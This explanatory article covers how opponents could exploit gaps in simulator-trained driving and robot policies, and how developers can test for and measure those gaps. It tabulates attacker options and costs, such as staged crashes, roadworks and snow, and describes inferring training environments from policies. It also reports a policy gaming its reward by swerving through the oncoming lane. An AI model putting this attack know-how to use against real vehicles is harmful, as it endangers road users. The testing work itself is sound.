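# How opponents can exploit models trained in simulation, and how to test and defend those models

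## Training in simulation and the opponent who knows how it was done

Developers of self-driving cars, robots and other machines train much of their control software in simulation before it operates in the physical world. The software steers a vehicle or robot through a computer model of the world, where crashes do no damage and years of driving can be simulated in a few days. Every simulation leaves something out. Engineers have mostly treated these omissions as a cause of accidents, but an opponent who knows, or has worked out, how the developers chose the training scenarios could also exploit the omissions to make the software fail.

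An exercise at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows the idea in its simplest form. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, as relayed by Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA was developing a system to warn a squad of soldiers that people were approaching. For six days Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day they played a game that anyone could win by touching the robot undetected. All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree (press accounts give no method for the other three). The system had learned to detect people walking, and none of these five looked like that. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by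 hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) that this was an early prototype, and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment.

The detector was trained on real people whom DARPA had asked to walk around, not in a simulator. Models trained in simulation have the same weakness, because somebody decides in advance what the training will contain and the model gets no examples of anything else. A team with a simulator makes many such decisions, from the grip of the road to how other drivers behave, and writes them into code and settings files that an outsider may be able to read. The Marines had supplied the detector's training data themselves, so they knew what it contained without reading any files.

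### How a policy learns in a simulator

A policy is a trained model that maps what it observes to actions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe in unusual detail how they trained one for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their procedure runs in a loop:

1. The scenario generator, the part of the training system that chooses the situations, picks a patch of the city map 200 metres square. It places 32 vehicles there, from bicycles to buses, and adds stationary cars, pedestrians on precomputed paths and traffic lights that change at random times.
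2. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects and the layout of the nearest 200 pieces of road. It chooses a steering angle and an acceleration.
3. The simulator, the software that stands in for the world, takes those actions and computes where everything will be a tenth of a second later.
4. A reward function scores the result. Reaching the next waypoint earns points; hitting something, leaving the road or crossing a red light's stop line costs them.
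5. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-scored actions become more likely. An episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds, and then the generator sets up another.

One graphics processor ran this loop for eight to ten days, and in that time the faster of the team's two models completed 630 years of simulated driving.

The set-up has two features that recur throughout the field, self-play and domain randomization. In self-play, a policy trains against or alongside copies of itself, and here the same policy drives all the moving vehicles. To stop the copies from behaving identically, Sisask and colleagues vary the reward from vehicle to vehicle, so that some drivers avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them. Domain randomization means varying the simulator's settings at random during training so that the real world looks like one more variation. Each vehicle gets its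 own friction coefficient, drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3, and its own error of up to ten per cent in how strongly it responds to steering and acceleration commands. The policy cannot observe any of these values. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, the policies made no meaningful progress when the team moved them to CARLA, a different driving simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics.

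Other teams randomize different parts of the simulation. *SimScale* (2026), on robots that handle objects, varies lighting, textures and colours because its policy works from camera images. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) trains robot hands in 16,384 simulated environments at once and adds random forces, sensor noise and dropped commands.

All this produces coverage, which is the set of situations, combinations and sequences that the scenario generator actually created in training. A settings file lists what a generator could create, but a finite run draws only a sample of it.

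The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real world behave, together with the loss of performance this difference causes. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a dynamics gap, where the simulated physics is wrong or lacks a mechanism; a distribution gap, where training does not cover what the robot meets; and an objective gap, where success in simulation is not real success. The Tartu policy is an example of an objective gap. Its simulated stop lines crossed only the lane entering a junction, and the policy learned to get round a red light by swerving through the oncoming lane, which had no stop line. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected to this maneuver.

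Simulation training is now routine in driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the robotaxi company's simulated driving at tens of billions of miles. It recommends simulated traffic that reacts to the car, both for rehearsing rare events and for reinforcement learning. Earlier that year, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next and can serve as a simulator. Waymo's version generates camera and lidar images of events such as a car coming the wrong way. The carmaker Xiaomi, in *DriveZero* (2026), runs up to 196,608 simulated worlds in parallel and uses self-play for the version it deploys on real roads. Simulation training was used earlier for legged robots. DARPA (2022) reported that four-legged robots from Berkeley crossed real terrain with a controller that had learned entirely in simulation.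 The approach has also spread to software that defends computer networks, where *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent can learn the quirks of a simplified simulator, score very well there, and then behave unpredictably on a real network.

### Two ways to fall outside coverage

The simpler way is for a real value to lie outside the simulated range. The friction coefficient in the Tartu simulator never falls below 0.7, but packed snow and ice give roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and Tartu has snowy winters. The policy's hardest braking command is 4 metres per second squared, which stops a car from 50 km/h in about 24 metres. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the same command needs about 49 metres. The policy did not encounter this in training, because even the most slippery simulated road could supply 6.9 metres per second squared. On a straight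 road, the brakes had always delivered at least nine-tenths of the deceleration it commanded. Both testers and opponents can find a gap like this by reading the list of simulated ranges.

The other way is harder to see, because every value can be within its range when the combination or sequence never occurred in training. Pedestrians in the Tartu simulator follow paths fixed before the episode starts, so they never respond to the car. The generator therefore can't produce a pedestrian who steps out, retreats when the car brakes and steps out again as it pulls away, even though that pedestrian's position and speed may be ordinary at each moment. The robot hands in *DexMimicAnything* have a similar gap. The generator draws the physical parameters once per environment, so training includes many values of each parameter but never one that changes halfway through a grasp.

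More computing cannot close this second hole by trying every possibility. The Tartu policy chooses among 91 actions (13 steering angles times 7 accelerations) ten times a second, so a single vehicle has 91²⁰⁰ possible action sequences in a 20-second episode. That number has 392 digits, while 630 years of driving come to about 2 × 10¹¹ steps. Most of the possible sequences are pointless swerving, and a good policy copes with situations that merely resemble the ones it has met, so the count shows only that even a very long run won't have tried everything. In situations it hasn't met, the policy depends on generalization, and nobody can tell from the settings file how well it generalizes.

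*Argus* (2026) shows how much an ordinary gap in training can matter. After self-play alone, its driving policy was hit from behind in 147 of the test scenes. After its developers extended the training to recorded traffic, the figure fell to 13. The policy had surely encountered cars following close behind during self-play, but those cars were plausibly always copies of itself that braked when it braked, whereas recorded traffic keeps to its recorded path. A column in the Chinese outlet DoNews, *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), makes the same point about Waymo's June recall of 3,871 robotaxis, some of which could enter closed construction zones on fast roads. It argues that training would certainly have included construction zones, and that the problem arises when they occur in new combinations with particular speeds, traffic and temporary signs. This is an outsider's diagnosis, and the column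 acknowledges that perception errors and planning errors can lead to the same wrong turn.

### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether a simulator-trained model is safe may be asking whether it will fail by chance, whether someone can make it fail, or whether knowing the simulator makes that easier. To distinguish these questions, let *s* be a scenario, P(*s*) the probability that it occurs in ordinary operation, and f(*s*) the probability that the model fails in it.

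The chance of an accidental failure is the sum of P(*s*) · f(*s*) over all scenarios, where P(*s*) is the probability that scenario *s* arises and f(*s*) is the probability that the model fails in it. A developer estimates this sum by driving a long way and counting failures. For an opponent trying to cause a failure, only the largest f(*s*) among the scenarios they can stage matters, regardless of P(*s*). A situation that arises once in three million kilometres adds almost nothing to the sum, but it may determine that maximum if an opponent can stage it with, for example, a rented van.

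A developer can measure how much an opponent gains from knowing the simulator's settings by comparing two opponents who have the same equipment and number of attempts, only one of whom is given the settings. If the informed opponent finds failures sooner, or finds worse ones, the knowledge helped. If both do equally well, keeping the simulator secret doesn't protect the model, and the developer should put that effort elsewhere.

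Sisask and colleagues describe a failure that illustrates all three questions. Their policy pulls out to pass a vehicle, another comes the opposite way, both brake, and neither moves again. Such stand-offs, together with stalls in tight turns, blocked the policy in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. That figure measures how often the policy gets stuck by chance. The benchmark does not test whether a hostile driver could cause a stand-off at will, because its other cars are not designed to cause one. Reading the paper might or might not help a driver cause one sooner than following the car around for a day would.

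The Marines showed that people could defeat one prototype detector. Their test didn't show whether knowing how the detector was trained helped them, because no second squad tried the same game without the six days of walking. A squad without that knowledge might also have thought of using a cardboard box.

### The gap as a route of attack

In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a July 2026 survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the sim-to-real gap is a security problem as well as an engineering one. In their view, domain randomization makes a policy robust to varied textures, masses or friction only when the real condition lies inside the randomized range. An opponent can therefore look for surfaces, lighting, objects, payloads or human behaviour that the simulation treats as safe but that are dangerous in reality. This opponent does not have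 to modify the model, whereas the one in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) tampers with the simulator before training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger later sets off. Liu and colleagues think the danger is greater when a world model checks the robot's plans, because the same error in the model can lead to both a dangerous plan and its approval.

The reasoning is broadly sound, but Liu and colleagues don't support it with an example of an attack. The research they cite at this point is about narrowing the gap between simulation and reality, and their table of representative attacks includes none that exploited that gap. Their condition is also only approximate, because policies sometimes cope outside the randomized range and can fail inside it when the combination of values is new.

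The opposing view is that broad enough simulation makes the real world a familiar case. The main evidence for it is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), which introduced a simulator named Gigaflow. A single policy, trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play and no human driving data, beat the specialist systems that had led three independent benchmarks. According to the paper, it also did so in recorded real-world scenarios among human drivers. Charraut and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, have since matched its benchmark performance with an open-source version. In robotics, *SimScale* handled real objects that had never appeared in its training, while the performance of rival methods dropped sharply on objects new to them.

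This is strong evidence about failures that happen by chance, and it counts against the claim that simulation cannot prepare a policy for real traffic. But breadth is harder to achieve than the headline result suggests. Sisask and colleagues followed much of the Gigaflow recipe, with models about a tenth of the size and a different map, and scored around 30 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93.

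There is much less evidence about deliberate attacks. The human drivers in recordings were making ordinary trips. In the Tartu simulator, whose rewards largely follow Gigaflow's, a driver may receive only a small penalty for crashing, but nothing in the reward encourages one vehicle to make another crash. The policy has therefore trained among many careless drivers but has encountered anything like an attack only by accident. Practice among reckless drivers probably does make a policy harder to attack, and each widening of the ranges removes some simple attacks. A developer can learn how many remain only by using an opponent to search for them.

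## Listing what the simulator assumes and measuring where it is wrong

Before attacking a model, a tester can write an assumption list, which records everything the simulator holds fixed, varies only within a range, or leaves out. Each item is a candidate attack, so the list speeds up the search for failures. Self-play driving is a good example because its developers have published their settings in detail.

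### Drawing up the list

Each entry has four parts: the range the simulator covers, the evidence about what happens in the real world, who could create conditions outside that range, and how difficult or expensive that would be for them. An engineer worried only about accidents would record just the first two. The tester goes through the simulator layer by layer, starting with sensors and appearance, then physics and timing, the behaviour of other actors, the order and correlation of events, and finally the rules and rewards.

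The ranges should come from code and settings files wherever possible, because papers are imprecise about them. The main text of *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* mentions penalties for running stop signs, but its appendix defines a penalty only for crossing a stop line at a red light. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict when they tried to reproduce the work, and were unsure which penalties Gigaflow had used.

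It also helps to note whether the policy can observe each value. Gigaflow varies how strongly a car responds to throttle and steering, between 0.8 and 1.25 times the normal response, and gives the policy that number as an input. The Tartu simulator varies the response over a smaller range but doesn't give the policy the number. If a heavy load changes a car's response but the number stays the same, the situation could be new to a policy trained in Gigaflow even when the response is well inside the training range, because in training the number matched the car.

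The hardest entries to find are things the simulator has no setting for. One place to look is a competitor's paper. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rival simulator, says that Gigaflow lacks construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb, jaywalking pedestrians and the geometry of real road maps. It adds that Gigaflow uses the same model of vehicle dynamics for every class of road user, so a truck is just a car with a bigger outline. Competitors have good reason to look hard for gaps, but also some reason to overstate them. Gigaflow does contain immobile vehicles, and its policy got through a test in which an accident blocked every lane but one.

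Failures that developers blame on the benchmark are another source for the list. In tests on CARLA, a fifth of the Gigaflow policy's infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react when the car tried to avoid them. Its developers consider these a limitation of the benchmark and argue that preventing such collisions would require drastic overfitting to that type of scenario. That is reasonable for estimating the accident rate, but the case belongs on the list because a person could deliberately behave the way CARLA's pedestrians do.

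### Self-play driving, layer by layer

The table lists the main entries for Gigaflow. The simulated ranges come from its developers' paper and from Wu and colleagues. The last two columns are rough judgements that a tester would want to check locally.

| Layer | What Gigaflow simulates | What happens in reality | Who could use the difference | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Positions, speeds and sizes of the 20 nearest road users within 200 m, with no explicit model of objects hiding one another | Walls and parked vans hide people, and detectors make errors | Anyone who can park a large vehicle | A day's van hire |
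| Physics | Braking of up to 5 m/s² on every surface | Packed snow and ice allow about 1 to 3 m/s² | Anyone who can choose the day and the place | Waiting for the weather |
| Timing | A decision every 0.3 s, available at once | A large model can take too long to produce a plan | Mainly the developer, by fitting slow hardware | Little opening for an outsider |
| Behaviour | All road users run one policy; up to 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply | Some drivers stage crashes for insurance money | Any driver | A car, and the risk of injury and prosecution |
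| Behaviour | No roadworks | Roadworks are common and their layout changes | Anyone with cones and signs | Very low |
| Order | Sharp braking begins at random moments | A hostile driver can wait until the next lane is full | One driver, or two working together | As for staged crashes, plus practice |
| Correlation | Each traffic light draws its timings independently, and a red lasts at most 10 s | Signals at a junction work together, and many reds last much longer | The road authority, or someone who breaks into the signals | High for an outsider |
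| Rules and rewards | A penalty for crossing the stop line at red | The law forbids entering the junction by any lane | A driver who blocks the lane at the line | A few minutes |

Some of these wrong assumptions do little harm. Because Gigaflow's lights are independent, a policy cannot count on cross traffic having a red whenever its own light is green, so this error probably makes it more cautious. The developers also found that the trained policy coped with the much longer reds in the benchmarks, although the simulator's ten-second limit on reds looks more worrying. They imposed the limit because a policy that discounts future rewards would otherwise learn to run the light instead of waiting.

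The largest omission is in the sensor layer, because training mostly bypasses sensors. *Pictura* (2026) points out that agents in large-scale self-play act on information that few if any on-board sensors can supply. Sisask and colleagues also assume perfect observation, and say their policy will need training with hidden objects and detection errors before it can work in practice. The simulator for such a policy has no setting that represents a camera system failure.

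Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, tried to close this gap with simple rendering. They trained a policy by self-play on exact positions, then used it to teach a second policy that saw only rendered images of a very plain world, with boxes for road users, flat strips for lanes and small spheres for traffic lights. Finally, they adapted the image-processing part to real pictures without changing the planning part. In a photorealistic simulator, the resulting policy scored 38.5 on average, against 35.7 for the same planner trained on human driving. On the hardest of the four levels, however, it scored 21.6 against 32.5. For a tester concerned about opponents, the result on the hardest level matters more than the average.

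A less obvious gap in the simulator's physics is what happens after an impact. Gigaflow detects collisions but does not simulate them, so the policy never practices controlling a car that another vehicle has just pushed.

### Copies that make way for each other

The clearest findings so far concern the behaviour layer, and most come from Tartu. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios in which two vehicles, both run by their policy, approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line. The vehicles never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scenario.

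The two copies evidently followed a shared convention unrelated to the road markings. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policy relies too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles, and its failures elsewhere are consistent with this. Of 56 failures they examined in a benchmark where the other cars follow a simple car-following formula, 14% occurred when a vehicle in front or to the side braked and the policy hit it. In another 11%, the policy moved into a lane that another vehicle was using, and that vehicle ran into it.

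Each vehicle in the Tartu simulator draws a collision penalty weight between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a careless driver. Pairs with a careless driver therefore crashed four or five times as often as other pairs, and it made little difference how careful the second driver was. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding collisions takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone. If that's right, a hostile driver has a considerable advantage against even a well-trained policy.

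Gigaflow's developers anticipated part of this problem. They wanted a defensive driver that did not need other people's cooperation, so they made some vehicles blind at times and made others brake without warning. But this bad behavior is random rather than timed to do the most damage.

The Gigaflow policy, its open-source successor and one of the two Tartu models have no memory and act only on the current state of the scene. They treat a driver who has braked suddenly three times in the last minute the same as one who has driven normally, if both have the same current position and speed. They cannot learn to respond more cautiously to the first driver, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can repeat it.

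The Tartu results show the effect of leaving a rule out of the reward. The city map stored yield signs and stop signs as the same object, and the developers treated them all as yield signs, with no penalty for driving over the line. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, there was no vehicle the policy needed to respond to. In 24%, the policy gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, the only group of much use to an opponent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

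Red-light violations also need to be sorted into exploits of the reward and disagreements between simulators. The swerve through the oncoming lane exploits the reward, but about 84% of the violations inspected arose because CARLA and the Tartu simulator disagree about a car that has already crossed the line when the light changes. A raw violation count would therefore have made the weakness look much bigger than it is. Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although its reward for them seems to have been very similar, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

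### What the mileage figures measure

Self-play projects often summarize robustness as the distance a policy drives between incidents. Charraut and colleagues trained OpenGigaflow entirely on synthetic driving in eight CARLA towns. They report about 680,000 km, or three simulated years, between infractions (collisions or departures from the road). The test used maps from training, and every other car was a copy of the same policy. They say the result doesn't reflect generalization to unseen behaviour or maps.

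The original Gigaflow figure of 3 million km was measured in an easier simulation than the one used in training. The developers removed the noise from the vehicle dynamics and restored CARLA's standard traffic lights. They cut the maximum number of vehicles from 150 to 50, set every driver to prioritize safety, and had each car perceive the others as 10 cm larger on every side. The policy also made about 15 decisions a second, up from about three in training. These are sensible choices for showing that simulated traffic can run for years without breaking down, but the two distances are not comparable, and neither shows how the policy would handle a driver who wants a crash. An assumption list should therefore put both under performance inside coverage.

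### Measuring the gap

The most direct way to measure the gap between a simulator and reality is a matched run. The tester starts the real machine and the simulated one in the same state, gives them the same commands or the same policy, and compares what happens. The tester repeats the run several times on each side, because real runs also differ from one another and only a difference beyond that spread counts as a gap. Self-play driving policies have not yet been tested this way. Gigaflow's developers worked entirely in simulation, and the Tartu team describes driving on real roads as its eventual goal.

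Recorded traffic makes it possible to compare simulated drivers with real ones in the same situations, without a test car. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark, starts a simulator from about one second of real traffic, lets simulated drivers take over for eight seconds, and scores how closely their behaviour matches what the people did. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.710 for ordinary self-play, 0.741 for self-play anchored to a model of human driving, and 0.766 for a leading model trained purely to imitate people. The gap between ordinary self-play and the imitation model was larger for speed and acceleration, where they scored 0.327 and 0.490. The self-play drivers trained for a billion steps, a thousandth of Gigaflow's run, so the figures don't establish how human-like self-play can become. The recordings also contain mostly ordinary drivers,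 so simulated traffic with a perfect score would be no more hostile than they were.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by KE:SAI, a research group helping to organize a driving benchmark, compares two plans with a recorded drive at 100 km/h. One plan stays in its lane and safely slows to 70 km/h, and its average distance from the recording is 18.75 metres. The other keeps its speed and swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, and its average distance is 0.90 metres. Judged by distance alone, the plan that leaves the road looks about twenty times closer to human driving. A comparison of real and simulated runs has the same problem, so it should count collisions, road departures and near misses as well as differences in position.

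A developer choosing between several policies may only need the simulator to rank them correctly. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of rank agreement, is the number of pairs of policies that the simulated and real tests rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

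Results published with OpenGigaflow give an example, although both tests are simulations. Charraut and colleagues list five planners' scores on two versions of the nuPlan benchmark, one where the other cars react to the planner and one where they don't. Nine of the ten pairs of planners keep the same order on both versions, so tau is 0.8. In the tenth pair, OpenGigaflow's self-play policy scores 9.1 points more than a planner trained by imitation when the other cars react, and 2.1 points less when they don't. A tester who looked only at the high overall agreement would miss that the self-play policy's rank depends on cooperative traffic.

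*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) ranks policies to choose one for a real walking robot. Late in training, a policy's simulated reward fluctuates without improving much, and engineers usually pick a version by trial and error on the robot. Khor and Weng instead take the states each version visited in simulation and give extra weight to the bad ones, keeping the new distribution within a fixed distance of the original. They rank the versions by the lowest average score this reweighting can produce. They report that this score predicted real performance better than the plain simulator score did.

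This is useful as a stress test, but their proof that it always ranks at least as well doesn't hold in general. The proof assumes that reweighting never increases the variance of the scores. If a policy fails in 1% of simulated states and the reweighting raises that to 5%, the variance rises from about 0.01 to nearly 0.05, and rare failures like these are what safety testers care about. The method also reweights only states that the simulator produced, so the worst case can't include anything the scenario generator left out.

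### From an error in one step to an error over a whole drive

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, shows how small errors in a simulator add up. Suppose one policy runs in the real world and in a simulator, with the same reward function, which gives between 0 and 1 at each step. The policy's value in each is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by *g*ᵗ, where the discount factor *g* is a little below 1. The value is therefore at most 1/(1 − *g*).

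Write V(*s*) for the value of starting from state *s* in the real world and U(*s*) for its value in the simulator. Let *e* be the largest error in one step, measured in total variation, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the world and the simulator give to any event at the next step. Since the immediate rewards are equal, they cancel:

V(*s*) − U(*s*) = *g* · (E_real[V(*s′*)] − E_sim[U(*s′*)])

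Here *s′* is the next state, and E_real and E_sim are averages over what the world and the simulator do next. Adding and subtracting E_sim[V(*s′*)] splits the difference in two:

V(*s*) − U(*s*) = *g* · (E_real[V(*s′*)] − E_sim[V(*s′*)]) + *g* · E_sim[V(*s′*) − U(*s′*)]

The first bracket compares averages of the same quantity under two distributions that differ by at most *e*. Because V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − *g*), that bracket is at most *e*/(1 − *g*). The last average cannot be larger than D, the biggest difference between V and U in any state. So

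D ≤ *g* · *e*/(1 − *g*) + *g* · D, and therefore D ≤ *g* · *e*/(1 − *g*)².

With *g* = 0.99, a per-step error of *e* = 0.001 can make the value wrong by as much as 9.9 out of a maximum of 100.

Gigaflow trained with *g* = 0.999. For the same *e*, and with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the lemma gives a bound of 999 out of a maximum of 1,000, which rules out almost nothing. The lemma is loose over such a long horizon. A tighter argument, which adds up the chance that the simulator has diverged from the world by each step, gives a bound of about 500. That is still half the maximum, for a simulator that goes wrong about once in a thousand steps, or once every five minutes at 0.3 seconds a step.

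In this lemma, *e* is the largest error in any state, which nobody can measure directly. Developers instead measure the average error over the states that came up in training or test drives. This average is informative about accidents, because states that are rare in testing are usually rare in service too, but an opponent can change how often those states occur. For example, if a simulator is exact in 99.9% of the states visited and completely wrong in the other 0.1%, a developer who measures its average error correctly will get 0.001. If an opponent can make the car spend half its time in the bad states, the average error rises to 0.5.

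More generally, the average error an opponent can cause is at most the measured average error multiplied by the largest factor by which they can make any state more frequent. In this example the factor is 500. If the opponent can reach a state that never occurred in training, the factor has no limit, so the measured average doesn't limit the error they can cause.

The simulator also has to predict how other drivers behave. If simulated drivers cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.001 and a hostile driver does so every time, the error at that step is 0.999, however good the tyre model is. A more accurate physics engine therefore does little against an opponent who attacks through behaviour.

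### How much of the world is in range

An assumption list also allows a rough estimate of how often the simulator's ranges cover every listed condition. Suppose the list has 20 conditions, such as road friction, visibility and the spacing of traffic, and each falls inside its simulated range 95% of the time. If the conditions are independent, all 20 are in range in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of situations. In the other 64%, at least one condition is out of range. Widening the ranges so that each condition is in range 99% of the time raises the share of situations with all 20 in range to 82%. Raising that share to 95% would require each condition to be in range about 99.7% of the time.

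Real conditions are correlated. Snow makes the road slippery, hides the lane markings, cuts visibility and changes how people drive, all at once. When out-of-range conditions cluster like this, they fall in fewer situations, so more than 36% of situations are wholly in range, but the rest have more conditions out of range at once, on average. Two independent conditions that are each out of range 5% of the time are both out of range 0.25% of the time, but if they always occur together, the figure is 5%. An opponent who waits for snow therefore gets several departures from training at once.

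None of these figures is a failure rate, because policies sometimes work when conditions are out of range and fail when they are in range. A developer with real driving logs can at least avoid assuming the conditions are independent by counting the recorded moments when all of them were in range at once. The remaining moments, grouped by which conditions were out of range together, are good places to start the attack.

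## Finding out what an opponent can learn about the simulator

The assumption list for Gigaflow came almost entirely from published papers, so an opponent could write most of it too. Before testing, a developer needs to decide how much more an opponent could find out, and whether it would help the opponent. Experiments show that outsiders can infer some facts about a simulator from the trained policy's behaviour alone. It is less clear that these facts make attacks easier, because an opponent who can try thousands of inputs on a copy of the model may not need them.

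### Rating the opponent's access

| What the opponent has | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Reading the simulated ranges, rewards and omissions, and planning attacks on paper | No rehearsal before the real attempt |
| Sight of the deployed system | Recording its reactions and training an imitation of it | Observation is slow, and the sensor readings stay hidden |
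| A copy to query | Submitting any input and reading the resulting action | The number of queries, and the developer's logs if the copy runs on the developer's servers |
| The same simulator | Training substitute policies and rehearsing attacks in private | The substitute may behave differently from the target |
| The weights | Calculating which change to the input alters the action most | The attack still has to work in the physical world |

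Opponents don't always reach these levels in order. A rival company might own the same simulator but have no access to the target's software, while someone who steals a robot can query it as often as they like without knowing how it was trained. A rating should therefore record separately whether the opponent has the simulator and how many trials they can run on the target.

Partners in joint training may also see each other's gradients, the numerical corrections that training makes to a model's weights. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that uses a sequence of gradients to reconstruct what a simulated robot saw and did. The attack recovered the actions almost perfectly, and the images with a typical error of about 11% of the brightness range.

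### How much is already public

An opponent can learn much about a self-play driving simulator from published papers. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), which describes a camera-based driving policy with a self-play teacher, gives the simulator's time step and a table of reward coefficients. It also says that the learned policy controls only vehicles, while the simulator places pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles by a fixed procedure, so an opponent would probably start with the pedestrians. Most of the reward terms come from Gigaflow, so someone who has studied one of these simulators already knows much about the other. *SHRED* (2026), which describes a rival system, notes that Gigaflow generates goals for pedestrians and cyclists the same way it does for cars.

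Some developers release their simulation and training tools. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, a mid-2026 announcement, describes an open platform with a simulator, a training framework with default reward functions, a model of how other traffic reacts, and training recipes. NVIDIA also promised to release the weights of a 32-billion-parameter driving model that summer, and suggests using it as a teacher for smaller models that run in cars. Even if a manufacturer that does this keeps its own weights private, an opponent can study the teacher.

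Running a simulator takes little computing power. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) trained each of its policies for 1.5 billion steps in the PufferDrive simulator, in about nine hours on one modest graphics processor. Gigaflow's training run used more than 500 times as many steps. Sisask and colleagues found that following a published recipe doesn't guarantee matching performance, so an opponent's substitute may have different weaknesses from the original.

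### Working out the training environment from the policy

An opponent can also infer details of the simulator from the policy's actions. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained an agent to reach a goal on a small grid map and then removed all the walls. The agent had memorized the map and still took its old route, which revealed something about where the walls had been.

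The team then tried to recover whole floor plans. The simulated robot sensed its distance from obstacles in eight directions and could move one cell or stay put. The attacker could query the policy but not see its weights. They also knew some rules that every plan obeyed: the free cells were all connected, there was one goal, and walls were one cell thick. The attack was a genetic search, which improves a set of guesses by keeping and recombining the best ones:

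1. Generate a set of random floor plans that obey the rules.
2. Find the best policy for each plan by training one on it.
3. Score each plan by how often its policy chooses the same action as the target policy.
4. Keep the highest-scoring plans. Create the rest of the next generation by splicing together pairs of good plans and flipping each cell between wall and free space with a probability of 5%.
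5. Repeat for many generations, run the whole search eight times from different starting points, and take the plan with the highest score.

On 20 test plans of 7 by 7 cells, the genetic search recovered an average of 95.83% of the map when the policy revealed a probability for every action, and 89.55% when it revealed only its chosen action. If the goal's position is known, 48 cells are left to guess, so the search got about two wrong in the first case and five in the second. Random search, with slightly more time, recovered 68.55% and 61.31%. Much of the map is therefore easy to get right, and the genetic search added less than its own percentages suggest.

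Pan and colleagues' other method suits an opponent who has a short list of possible training environments. The opponent trains several "shadow" policies in each candidate environment, runs every shadow policy in all the candidates, and records the mean and variance of its rewards in each. With N candidates, this gives 2N numbers per policy. The opponent trains a classifier to identify a policy's training environment from these numbers, then runs the target policy in the same candidates and gives its numbers to the classifier.

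The team trained 32 policies per candidate environment, using eight to train the classifier and the rest to test it:

| Simulated system | What differed between candidates | Candidates | Correct by chance | Correct with shadow policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction, motor strength | 6 | 17% | 81.3% |
| Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner | The same three properties | 6 | 17% | 82.3% |
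| Bipedal Walker | A speed setting for the robot's body | 9 | 11% | 88.9% |
| TORCS, a driving simulator | Surface friction | 5 | 20% | 94.3% |

The driving result is the most relevant here, because road friction obviously belongs on an assumption list. It also shows that the method doesn't depend on each policy doing best in its own training environment. A policy trained on normal roads drove equally well on rough and very rough ones, but the overall pattern of scores usually still identified where it had trained.

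### Why these results may not carry over

Different environments can produce the same policy, so in general nobody can recover the environment exactly. In one floor-plan example, one of the two policies revealed only its chosen actions. Guesses about that policy matched its behaviour more closely than guesses about the other policy did, but the maps were less accurate, with about 70% of cells correct. So a good match in behaviour is weak evidence that the opponent has found the right simulator.

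Pan and colleagues also gave the attacker the reward function and the full set of states and actions. Published reward tables make this assumption more realistic. For unpublished rewards, *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) studied the reverse problem, giving the attacker the environment and the policy and reconstructing the reward. It also tested differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training to limit what the trained policy reveals. In 24 small grid worlds, the reconstruction error didn't depend on the strength of the privacy setting. This suggests that the noise gave the reward little protection, though it doesn't show that the reconstructions were accurate. An opponent who knows neither the reward nor the environment has a harder problem than either paper studied.

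The most important limit is that every target policy had learned in a single fixed environment. Pan and colleagues expected policies that work across many environments to leak less, because a robot that can navigate any building doesn't need to memorize one. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, and it applies to most of the driving and robot policies discussed so far, which train with domain randomization.

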